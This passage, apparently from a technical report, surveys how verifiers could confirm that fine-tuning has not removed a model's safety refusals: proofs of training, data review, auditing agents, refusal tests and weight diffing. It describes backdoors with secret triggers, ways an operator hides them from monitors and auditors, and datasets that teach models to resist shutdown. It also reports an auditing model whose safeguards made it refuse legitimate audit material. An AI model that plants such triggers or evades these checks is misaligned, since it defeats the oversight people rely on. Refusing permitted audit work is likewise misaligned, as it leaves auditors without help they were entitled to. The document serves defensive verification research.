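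To make such a proof, the operator rewrites the training step as equations between whole numbers, using remainders after division by a large prime. It commits to the weights, the data and the intermediate values, then shows that the equations hold. Checking them one by one would take about as much work as the training, so the proof combines many equations into a few random checks.

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a sum of products. Suppose the operator claims that one such sum, with 4,096 terms, equals S. Since 4,096 is 2¹², we can label each term with 12 binary digits and write the terms as values of a polynomial f(b₁, …, b₁₂). The *sumcheck protocol* then works like this:

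1. The operator sends a polynomial g₁(x), which should equal the sum of f(x, b₂, …, b₁₂) over all values of the other 11 digits.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = S. It then picks a random number r₁.
3. The operator now has to show that g₁(r₁) is the sum of f(r₁, b₂, …, b₁₂), which has only 2,048 terms. They repeat the procedure for the next digit.
4. After 12 rounds only f(r₁, …, r₁₂) is left, and the verifier checks this one value against the commitments.

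If S is wrong, the operator must send a wrong g₁ to pass step 2. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a random r₁ will almost certainly leave the operator with another false claim to prove. This continues until the last check exposes the false claim. Real systems handle a whole matrix at once, and can derive the random numbers from hashes so the operator and verifier don't have to exchange messages. For functions that are hard to write as additions and multiplications, the operator proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

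These proofs have improved quickly. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) took less than a second to prove one update of an image classifier with 10 million weights. *VeriLoRA* (Xia and colleagues) reports proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, which is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Commitments take another 156 to 554 seconds.

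At 249 seconds per step, proving job A's 375 steps for a 13-billion-weight model would take one GPU about 26 hours, if the steps were the same size as in those tests. This is slow but practical for an important model. A developer with 300 such fine-tunes a week would need about 46 GPUs running continuously. The largest current models would need far more GPU time, and memory may become the limit first. Proving one step for a 7-billion-weight model allocates 2.9 TB in total, and fits on one GPU only because the system handles one layer at a time.

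Akgül and colleagues report lower times, 17 to 31 seconds per step. Their system folds the proofs for all the steps into one certificate of about 4 to 6 MB, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. But Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement this is.

GPUs usually train with floating-point numbers, whose rounding is awkward to express as equations, so all these systems instead prove a calculation that uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. The two methods give slightly different weights, and the proof covers only the fixed-point ones, so the operator has to deploy those.

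### Could proofs work for the largest models?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the floating-point calculation itself, but only for sampled parts. Before training begins, the operator commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the training step. During training, the GPUs build Merkle trees over six sets of intermediate values in each layer, and a device controlled by the auditor hashes the traffic between machines. The auditor later picks a step and some of its values. The operator reruns that step and proves that the chosen values follow from the committed ones under the chip's actual rounding.

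They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. They contrast this with the earlier estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proofs would multiply the cost about 500,000 times. Most of the saving comes from testing only a small sample of the numbers in each large matrix. The auditor tests 4,605 numbers chosen at random, which is enough to catch a change to 1 per cent of the matrix almost every time. If the operator changed only one number in 10,000, the same test would catch it about 37 per cent of the time.

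The 2 to 10 per cent figure is an estimate for an unbuilt system, and it applies only to *dense pre-training*, in which every token uses all of the model's weights. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. The researchers call this the riskiest part of their plan and say they would have to redesign the plan if they hit a fundamental obstacle there. They think a working prototype could take about 36 months. Extending the design to reinforcement learning is one of 13 problems they leave open.

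The design is also a poor fit for jobs like A and B. The auditor's device records only traffic between machines, and a small fine-tune can run on one machine. In that case, the verifier would have no independent record to compare with the operator's commitments.

More recently, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, tested the finished model instead of proving the training steps. The operator commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the operator proves how well the model predicts them. The amount of computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the calculation that they measured took 131 seconds to prove. This private form of property certificate gives the verifier a trustworthy score on the auditor's texts, but no evidence of which data the operator used to train the model.

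## If the data, code and settings are known, can a reviewer tell what the job will do?

Suppose the certificates for jobs A and B have passed all these checks, and the operator has opened both datasets to a reviewer. The semantic gap has moved from the weights to the data, because the verifier knows exactly what the operator trained each model on but still has to work out what the models learned from it.

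In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020), of Germany's federal office for information security, proposed a signed record of training, much like a process certificate, but warned that it guarantees only that the developer used the listed data. Somebody still has to look for manipulated examples. Checking entirely by hand is typically unrealistic, and the automatic methods of the time weren't reliable against sophisticated attacks. Replay can catch an operator who swaps examples after committing to them, which is the kind of poisoning that Jin and colleagues calculated detection rates for. But if the harmful examples were in the dataset from the start, replay also confirms only that the operator used them.

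In principle, a reviewer who has everything the certificate lists can calculate the weights exactly. But the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read, so the reviewer is left with the same problem the verifier started with. To learn more without testing the model, the reviewer has to predict its behaviour from the training examples, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on the examples.

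### Openly harmful examples

Job B as described so far is the easy case, because a reviewer would probably need to read only a few of its compliant answers. Toxicity detectors can help with the rest by filtering out explicitly harmful examples, as Wang and colleagues note in their work on danger directions.

Mixing harmful examples with ordinary ones doesn't necessarily hide them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to secretly serve one party's interests, with harmful examples making up 12.5, 6.25 or about 3 per cent of the data. The hidden behaviour appeared about equally often at all three levels, in 56 to 65 per cent of the tests meant to trigger it. When a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the datasets, it picked out the harmful examples with high precision even when they were rare. Most of the examples it flagged were harmful, though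 it may have missed others. Missed examples matter less here than they would for a filter, because a verifier needs to find only one harmful example to stop the job.

People couldn't do all this reading themselves. At 30 seconds per example, job A's 1,000 examples would take more than eight hours, and 300 such jobs a week would need over 60 full-time readers. Some datasets would also be hard to judge. A poison-control centre has good reason to train a model on questions about lethal doses, and its dataset might look much like part of job B's.

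### Ordinary data that weaken refusals

A developer can know all its own data, code and settings and still be surprised by the result. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, describe a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The company discovered only after release that the dataset had made the model more dishonest.

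Refusals can weaken in the same way. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, with about 1 and 7 billion weights, on versions of two widely used collections of everyday questions and answers that had no safety-related questions. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests, and in every case the fine-tuned model complied with substantially more of them than the base model did.

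They then looked for the cause by replacing the answers in both collections with ones the smaller model had written. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers did much less damage, and with one collection it even made the model slightly safer at first. A reviewer who read both versions would find the same questions with two sets of harmless answers. The damage seems to depend on how the answers differ from what the model would have written, and a reader can't see that difference in the dataset.

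The random seed also made a difference. In the most extreme case, models that differed only in their seed complied with anywhere from 73 to 82 per cent of the unsafe requests. The certificate records the seed, but nobody can tell from job A's 19f4 whether it will make the model more or less compliant. An operator could also try many seeds and keep the model that refused least, unless the verifier chose the random number that goes into the seed.

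Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data covers only a narrow, harmless subject. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of two models, though less than openly harmful data did. Guo and colleagues argue that training on harmless data disrupts a mechanism on the model's output side that routes harmful requests to refusals.

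The effect of medical training is hard to predict too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical version broke safety rules less often in only seven of the 14 pairs, and the average difference of about three percentage points could easily be chance. MedGemma did worse than its counterpart at 4 billion weights but better at 27 billion. The models came from different developers who used different methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of medical data. Still, a verifier shouldn't assume that a job resembling job A has left the model's refusals intact.

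A verifier who cares only whether the model still refuses doesn't need to know whether any loss of refusals was accidental. But a dishonest operator can use accidents as an excuse. If a medical fine-tune weakens the model's refusals, the operator can truthfully say that this often happens.

### When no single example looks harmful

Published work has also shown that someone can remove a model's safeguards by choosing fine-tuning data in which no single example looks harmful. A filter that scores examples one at a time can't reliably detect this, because the effect depends on the whole dataset and the particular model.

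In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation tool over the datasets behind eight harmful fine-tunes. The tool flagged nothing in most of the datasets. The two with the most flags were built around an ordinary dataset in which the tool already flags about 11 per cent of examples. In one of these two, it flagged none of the harmful examples, and those it did flag included a musing on the nature of death.

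Experts judging a dataset as a whole do only a little better than random guessing. Ye and colleagues, of the research organisation Transluce and Berkeley, showed machine-learning researchers datasets from a set of 64 that varied in difficulty, each with about 150 examples. They asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause, such as resisting shutdown or giving instructions for self-harm. Participants saw ten examples at first and could open the rest, but looked beyond the first ten in only 35 per cent of trials. The 21 participants who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the dataset did cause in 63 per cent of trials. Random guessing would have been right half the time, because many of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviours.

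GPT-5.6 was right in 86 per cent of trials, but this overstates its skill. It named the specific behaviour under study in 57 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the researchers and 12.5 per cent by chance. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets happened to cause. It also chose from a list, which a reviewer of a real fine-tune would not have. In a separate test on all 6,575 datasets in the collection, an AI auditor made four open-ended guesses for each, and for 19 per cent of the datasets, none of the guesses matched.

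Two of these results are encouraging for review. The researchers were more accurate when they said they were more confident, so a reviewer who feels unsure could usefully pass the dataset to someone else. Ye and colleagues also trained five other models on the datasets, and 72 per cent of the datasets had their effect on all five. The effects therefore come largely from the data, and a good enough method might be able to predict them.

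### An auditor that sees the data and both models

Egler and colleagues gave their auditor, an AI agent, more information. It could read the training data and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. The agent decided when to stop investigating and then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a job as flagged if its score reached a threshold, which they could raise to reduce false alarms.

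They tested it on eight harmful fine-tunes from the literature and five harmless ones, all made from OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service. Several of the harmful models looked safe in ordinary tests and misbehaved only when a request took a particular form. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, and the study covers more than 1,400 audits. The table shows the share of harmful-model audits that ended in a flag when the researchers allowed false alarms in 0, 1 or 5 per cent of harmless-model audits.

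| What the auditor could use | 0% false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test of 330 harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and summaries of the whole dataset | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
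| Data, questions and a test the auditor could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, adaptable test and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these except the standard test, plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The auditor achieved almost nothing by questioning the models without seeing the data. The adaptable test helped so much because an auditor with the data could read some examples, guess what form of request would get a harmful answer, and try it. Summaries of the whole dataset helped the auditor notice harmful examples that it tended to miss when they were few among many ordinary ones. With all the tools available, it caught each of the eight harmful models at least some of the time.

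The headline result, 56.2 per cent detection at 1 per cent false alarms, is less reliable than it looks. The false-alarm rate comes from 100 audits of five harmless models, so 1 per cent is a single audit. One or two high scores could explain why adding the ability to run code raised detection from 4.2 to 56.2 per cent in the 1 per cent column but hardly changed it in the next. The researchers also chose the best set of tools and the threshold using the same 13 models that produced this result, so performance on new models could well be worse.

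Some harmless models got high scores for good reasons. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and training on everyday instructions weakened refusals in the way Fraser and colleagues describe. Another high score was a mistake that should worry the hospital in job A. The auditor rated a harmless dataset about proteins and disease as dangerous because it misclassified the contents as false medical information.

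Egler and colleagues gave a second agent the reports of ten audits and let it investigate further. Using only the data and questions put to the models, this method caught 49.4 per cent of the harmful fine-tunes with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single audit. Allowing 5 per cent false alarms raised the detection rate only to 55.8 per cent, so repeating the audit mainly removed random errors. Even then, nearly half of the harmful jobs went undetected.

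The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model much less capable than today's. Egler and colleagues found that two other models were less able to draw harmful answers out of the fine-tuned models. The larger Claude Opus 4 would have been hard to use because its safeguards made it refuse to engage with some of the material. A current model would probably catch more, although Ye and colleagues found that larger models weren't always better at predicting what a dataset would do.

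Newer methods rely less on the dataset. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. In a test on nine models with a hidden harmful behaviour, one of its five best guesses was right 57.8 per cent of the time, and it identified the behaviour at least once in seven of the nine. *CANARY* (2026) compares the internal activity of the base and fine-tuned models, because harmful examples that make up only 1 to 5 per cent of the data may leave no trace in ordinary answers.

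### How many of the flags would be right?

Suppose a fine-tuning service runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which ten are meant to remove safeguards. At the rates that Egler and colleagues report, the auditor would flag 5.6 of the ten and about 100 of the harmless 9,990. The chance that a flagged job is harmful is

P(harmful | flag) = (0.562 × 10) / (0.562 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990) ≈ 0.053

or roughly one in twenty. If the true false-alarm rate were 5 per cent, which 100 audits can hardly rule out, it would be closer to one in a hundred.

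This is still a useful result for the service. If a person spends four hours on each of the roughly 106 flagged jobs, the review takes about 420 hours, compared with 40,000 hours for every job. A basic audit costs about $1 in computing, while the average fine-tune in the study cost $120. The bigger problem is that about four harmful jobs pass unflagged. A service might accept that if it can watch how customers use their models afterwards, but a verifier worried about a coup might not, because one missed job could be enough to make a coup possible.

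At the same rates, a flag is more likely to be right when the verifier already suspects a particular operator. The earlier assumption of a one in twenty chance that the operator ran job B gives odds of 1 to 19. A flag is about 56 times as likely for a harmful job as for a harmless one, so it raises the odds to about 3 to 1. That would justify stopping the job and investigating. But a clean audit only lowers the chance from 5 per cent to about 2.3 per cent, because the auditor misses so many harmful jobs.

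These calculations count every flag on an honest job as an error. But if the Kashmiri model really had lost some of its refusals, a verifier who cares about refusals would want to know. Well over one in twenty flags could therefore be useful, though most of the useful ones would point to accidental losses.

### Why an operator is harder to review than a customer

Egler and colleagues designed their auditor for a company that sells fine-tuning and distrusts its customers. The company trained the base model, wrote the training code and runs the audit, while the customer supplies little more than a file of examples. An operator who wants to remove the safeguards controls the model, the code, the audit and the examples.

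The effect of the data depends on the code, since a loss function could use a thousand polite refusals to make refusing less likely. The reviewer therefore has to read the two together, and the code for a large run may be long and change every week. The operator may also have trained the base model, and could have prepared it so that one step of harmless training makes it unsafe, as in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. Any harmless dataset would then have a harmful effect, and reading the examples would not reveal it.

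The operator can also practise on its own copy of the auditor, trying out datasets privately and submitting only one that passes. A customer whose jobs keep failing review, by contrast, attracts attention and can lose the account. If each of the operator's attempts had an independent 44 per cent chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 82 per cent of the time. The operator would also choose the method that auditors find hardest to detect, rather than one at random from the eight in the study, so the average of 56.2 per cent overstates the verifier's chances.

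The auditing agent is an AI model, and the operator may be the company that makes it. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract their auditor with misleading material in the data, but they expect that a sophisticated adversary might succeed. An operator who supplies the auditor can alter it directly. The verifier should therefore use an auditing model from another company and keep its instructions and tests secret.

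### Restricting which jobs may run

If reviewers can't reliably judge an arbitrary job, a verifier could approve only jobs that leave the operator few choices. The medical training recipe described earlier, which a thousand hospitals could use once it was approved, is a template for such jobs. It fixes the base model, code, loss function and settings, and only the examples vary. Reviewers can then read the code carefully once, and the process certificate shows that each job used it.

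A template can also require training methods that protect refusals. *RefusalGuard* describes one that restricts how fine-tuning can alter the parts of the model involved in refusing. It preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA during training on school mathematics, with little loss of mathematical ability. Without a process certificate, the verifier would have to trust the operator to use such a method.

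Before approving a template, evaluators could train 50 models with different medical datasets and seeds and test whether each still refuses. If none failed, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for similar jobs is below 6 per cent. That is good evidence about accidents, but much weaker evidence about an operator who picks the examples deliberately, because the next dataset might not resemble the 50.

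Requiring data from an independent source addresses this more directly. A publisher or a group of hospitals could sign the Merkle root of its own collection before the operator plans the job, and the certificate would show that every example came from that collection. A public random draw, not the operator, should select the examples, because there are about 10³⁴³² ways to pick 1,000 from a million, and some selections may weaken refusals much more than others.

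The verifier then has to trust the source, and screening may not help if the source is bad. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested four kinds of filter on a mixture of 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and 100 planted by a malicious contributor. Most of the filters found none of the 100. The best had an F1 score (which penalizes both misses and false alarms) of 0.378, about what a filter would get by finding 23 of the 100 with no false alarms. The planted examples were meant to steal other contributors' data rather than weaken refusals, but the filtering problem is the same, since every example looked ordinary.

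Limits on the size of a job do little to protect the model. Guo and colleagues needed only 100 harmless examples to break the model's refusals, and Egler and colleagues cite earlier work in which ten examples chosen for the purpose were enough. A size limit does make it practical to read every example. Restricting a job to one purpose also makes review easier, because a conversation about explosives stands out among clinical notes. Even with both restrictions, the verifier can't tell from them what training on the permitted examples will do.

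The verifier could also require the training data to include safety examples, such as dangerous requests with proper refusals. In *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), training on everyday instruction data that included some discussion of safety raised a model's rate of unsafe answers from 40.8 to 41.9 per cent. Similar data without it raised the rate to 44.9 per cent. This three-point benefit is small compared with the nine-point difference that Fraser and colleagues saw from changing the seed alone in another model.

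Added safety data protect even less against a deliberate attack. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test on GPT-4 in which an attack got past four defences used together: screening the data, adding safety data, testing the fine-tuned model and filtering its answers. A template should therefore include safety data as an easy precaution against accidents, but a verifier shouldn't approve a suspicious job because it includes them.

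### Predicting the effect before training

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments to test a way of forecasting what a dataset will teach. It uses the model's hidden states, the numbers that its layers calculate as they process text:

1. Run the base model on the training examples and record the hidden states at the end of each.
2. Average them over the examples, giving h for each layer.
3. Ask the base model test questions, adding a multiple of h to its own hidden states a as it answers: ã = a + αh.
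4. Measure how its answers change.

The method needs no training and took about a fifth of the computing time. The researchers applied it to data that people and AI models had already screened. The data appeared unrelated to the preferences they taught, and both a keyword search and a GPT-4o reviewer predicted they would have no effect. The table compares the forecasts with what happened when the researchers trained a model with 14 billion weights.

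| Measured behaviour | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the panda as favourite animal | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Names Ronald Reagan as favourite leader | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| Names New York as favourite place | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe answers, everyday instructions without safety topics | 40.8% | 44.9% | 52.1% |
| Unsafe answers, secure computer code | 40.8% | 47.9% | 45.1% |

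The forecasts usually had the right direction, unlike those of the other reviewers. But the method badly underestimated the effect for Reagan and predicted the wrong direction for New York. The researchers also tried several values of α and reported the best result, and a verifier who doesn't yet know the outcome may not be able to tell which value is best. They tested only datasets in which every example carried the preference. They expect mixtures with ordinary data to be harder to forecast, and an operator acting deliberately would probably use a mixture.

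Other researchers use gradients, which show how each example would change the weights. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) proposes screening a new dataset this way before a developer merges it into a larger one, and removing the examples most likely to make the model less safe. The method can also find examples that push a model towards other unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, if the developer supplies samples of it, so a verifier would have to think of the behaviour in advance.

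Some methods forecast the results of a training run but not its safety. *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts how well a fine-tuned model will perform, using statistics about the dataset and a short trial run, and warns readers not to treat its method as a safety filter. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) is closer to a safety forecast, because it studies when training a model on some values changes its behaviour on others. It is meant to help developers decide which values to teach, so it assumes that they want the training to go well.

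A reviewer with the data, code and settings can train the model and see what it does, since a job as small as A or B takes about a minute on one GPU. Forecasting the result would save very little computing here, though it could save a great deal when a developer is deciding what to add to a large training run.

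## Can testing the fine-tuned model settle the matter?

Sending the model requests and reading its answers is a very good way to detect the simplest form of safeguard removal. Suppose job B has made the model comply with 90 per cent of dangerous requests of every kind, and a tester sends it 20 of them. The chance that it refuses ten or more is about seven in a million. If the base model refused nearly all such requests, the tester can tell within a minute that the refusals are gone, without access to the data, the code or the operator's explanation.

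*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It adds that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A verifier therefore has to test each fine-tune, even if its base model was hard to tamper with.

A longer test can also find partial removal. If a model refuses all 300 requests drawn at random from a large pool, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it complies with fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in that pool. At 100 tokens per answer and the GPU speed measured in *Attestable Audits*, the test takes about two and a half minutes. A TEE can bind the score to the model's digest. The test also catches a medical fine-tune that accidentally weakened refusals, which reviewers are bad at predicting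 from the data. Testing can therefore detect plain removal, which neither the hash nor a review of the data can do.

### When the model complies only under a condition

The 95 per cent confidence applies only to requests like those in the pool. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model that exploits this limit. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on 313 harmful and 313 harmless requests. Each request appeared twice, once with the made-up word "BadMagic" inserted somewhere and once without it. The model learned to refuse a harmful request unless it contained the word.

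The finished model complied with harmful requests it had not seen in training 95 per cent of the time with the word and 0 per cent of the time without it. It would get a perfect score on an ordinary refusal benchmark. The training set had 1,252 examples, which makes the job about the same size as job B.

The trigger, the condition that switches on such a backdoor, can be a subject rather than a strange word. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another model to mention whales whenever a prompt concerned classical music. It did so for 79 per cent of new prompts about classical music and 2 per cent of others. An operator could also use a writing style or a password known to only a few people.

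To see how many tests a hidden condition would take, let q be the share of the tester's requests that happen to meet it, and suppose that the model always complies when one does. The chance that n requests expose the model is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

which is the same formula as for replaying randomly chosen training steps. For a small q, the tester needs about 3/q requests to have a 95 per cent chance.

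| What the tester knows | Share of requests that meet the condition | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| The condition itself | All | 1 |
| Nothing, but the condition is a subject that the test touches on | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Nothing, and the condition is rare in the test | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| That the trigger is some four-token phrase | 1 in 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row uses an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long for a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are 49,152⁴ possible phrases of that length. A machine that tried a million phrases a second would need about 185,000 years to try them all.

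This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a model trained on one trigger probably also responds to close variants, as Khilar notes. A tester can also try tokens one at a time. Petrowitsch and colleagues added every token in the vocabulary to three harmless prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the start of the model's answer. Part of the trigger ranked second for the BadMagic model, but no part ranked higher than 1,196th for any of five other models. A tester worried that a trigger disables refusals might do better by adding the tokens to dangerous requests.

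Running more tests helps much less than knowing the condition. When q is small, sending ten times as many requests makes detection at most ten times as likely, while a tester who learns the condition needs only one or two requests. If nothing in the test meets the condition, q and P are both zero, however large n is. An operator who knows roughly what the tests look like can choose a condition they are unlikely to meet.

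*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports a mild case of this with no adversary involved. Two automated methods compared a fine-tuned model with its base on 1,000 ordinary prompts. Fine-tuning had taught the model to make hidden assumptions about gender, which rarely showed on those prompts. Both methods described real differences between the models, but these were side effects of the training, such as more repetitive text.

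### Could a cleverer method always find the condition?

Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, seems to show that testing cannot settle the matter. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It says that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property. Complying with a dangerous request under some condition looks like such a property.

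But Rice's theorem depends on programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory. A language model with a fixed number of weights, a maximum input length and fixed-precision numbers has a finite number of possible inputs, so the theorem doesn't rule out testing them all. Doing so is impractical because a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens allows about 10⁵¹⁸¹ different inputs of 1,000 tokens.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given transformer encoder produce a chosen result. A transformer encoder is a relative of today's language models that reads text without writing any. For the idealised encoders that theorists often study, no procedure can always answer the question. Some procedure can if the input has a maximum length, or if the encoder's numbers have a fixed width, as they do in real machines.

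Verifying a network's behavior on all possible inputs can take too much computation. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If an analyst fixes which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear formula that a computer can check quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The general problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast for every network, though a particular model could be easier to check.

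Cryptography gives a stronger reason to doubt that testing can settle the matter. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any model using a digital signature scheme. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest, and misbehaves only if it is. If the scheme is secure, nobody can make a valid signature without the private key, so a tester who can only ask the model questions will never find an input that exposes the backdoor, however many they could feasibly ask.

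An auditor who can read the weights might notice the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some simpler learning methods which train on top of randomly chosen features, a backdoor can be undetectable even to an auditor who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. Language models aren't trained this way, so the proof doesn't cover them, but it gives the verifier another reason to choose the random number that goes into the seed.

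*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a large class of deep networks. The backdoored models are statistically so close to ones without a backdoor that even an auditor with all the weights and unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. The backdoor gives its owner pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, but it doesn't make a language model drop its refusals on command.

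These constructions all need more than training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor installed only through the answers in its training data can't have this kind of protection. The argument is short:

1. The operator has a set S of example requests, each labelled according to whether it meets the secret condition. Those that do are paired with bad answers.
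2. The operator trains on S, and the resulting model misbehaves on new requests that meet the condition and behaves on the others.
3. That model is therefore itself a detector for the condition, because anyone can feed it a request and see whether it misbehaves.
4. So a defender with as many labelled examples as the operator used can run the same training and get an equally accurate detector.

If a condition is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, training on examples can't teach it to a model either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, but did no better than chance when recovering the secret was as hard as solving a standard cryptographic problem.

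The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which a tester with only the finished model doesn't have. It also doesn't cover attacks that use the randomness of training, inputs optimised against the secret, or direct edits to the weights. Kaneko mentions a 2024 construction that writes the hidden check directly into the weights. In theory, then, questioning a language model can't by itself rule out a backdoor if the operator was free to change the weights in any way. An operator limited to honest training on a known dataset has far fewer ways to plant one.

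### Comparing a fine-tune with its base

An auditor who holds both the base and the fine-tuned weights can look for what the training changed instead of guessing conditions. Researchers call this model diffing. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract each base matrix W from its fine-tuned version W′ and break the difference into parts, strongest first:

W′ − W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

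In each part, v is a pattern that the layer has learned to react to, u is what the layer now adds to the model's running calculation when that pattern appears, and σ is the strength of the reaction. The strongest parts matched newly learned behaviours. While the model is in use, a monitor can compare the model's internal activity with each u and flag unusual matches. According to Khilar's survey of the field, this catches 56 to 100 per cent of prompts that contain a trigger, with false alarms on at most 1 per cent of harmless ones. But the monitor reacts only when somebody uses the trigger, so it can't show before release that a model is safe.

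Petrowitsch and colleagues turn the same directions into words, which requires no trigger:

1. Take the four strongest directions u from each matrix that writes into the model's running calculation.
2. Estimate what the remaining layers would do to each direction.
3. Rank 72,558 tokens by how strongly the result pushes the model towards saying them.

For a model with a hidden habit of mentioning whales, the top-ranked token was "whale". The test covered 12 models with five kinds of backdoor, and for 11 of them a revealing word appeared among the ten top-ranked tokens.

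The BadMagic model shows the limits of this result. Its revealing words were refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which ranked first or seventh depending on the training method. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with every harmful request refused. In the LoRA version, the refusal words ranked just as high for the control. The method had detected that training affected refusals, but not whether a trigger switches them off. An auditor of job A would still want to know this, since teaching medical vocabulary shouldn't need to change refusals. But adding safety examples to the medical data would probably make the same words rank high.

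Other methods look for traces of fine-tuning when the model processes ordinary text. *Diff Mining* (2026) finds the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and related methods compare the internal activity of the original and fine-tuned models. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to hide the whale backdoor from each method. The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked whale-related word, and a rank of 1 is a clear detection.

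| How the operator hides the backdoor | Weight changes | Internal activity | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalise whale words on ordinary prompts during training | 1 | 368 | Over 8,000 |
| Reorder and rescale the hidden units | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Train only the matrices that read, not those that write | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No method withstood every evasion, and an operator could try to combine several evasions. In these experiments, the backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data. An operator hiding a few bad examples in a large medical fine-tuning job would leave a weaker signal, and the researchers haven't tested how much weaker.

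Khilar's method looks for the trigger itself. For each token k, it takes the token's usual internal representation x in the base model, multiplies it by the weight change ΔW, and measures the length of the result, ‖ΔWx‖. A token that training taught the model to watch for should give an unusually large value. On its own this measure is nearly useless, because any two fine-tunes of the same base amplify many of the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its average μ and standard deviation s across a few fine-tunes known to be clean:

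z = (‖ΔWx‖ − μ) / s

The candidate trigger token is the one with the highest z in any of the early layers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, it was part of the real trigger phrase. A version that corrects for differences in training settings flagged none of six clean models. But with so few models, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 39 per cent would still pass that test one time in 20.

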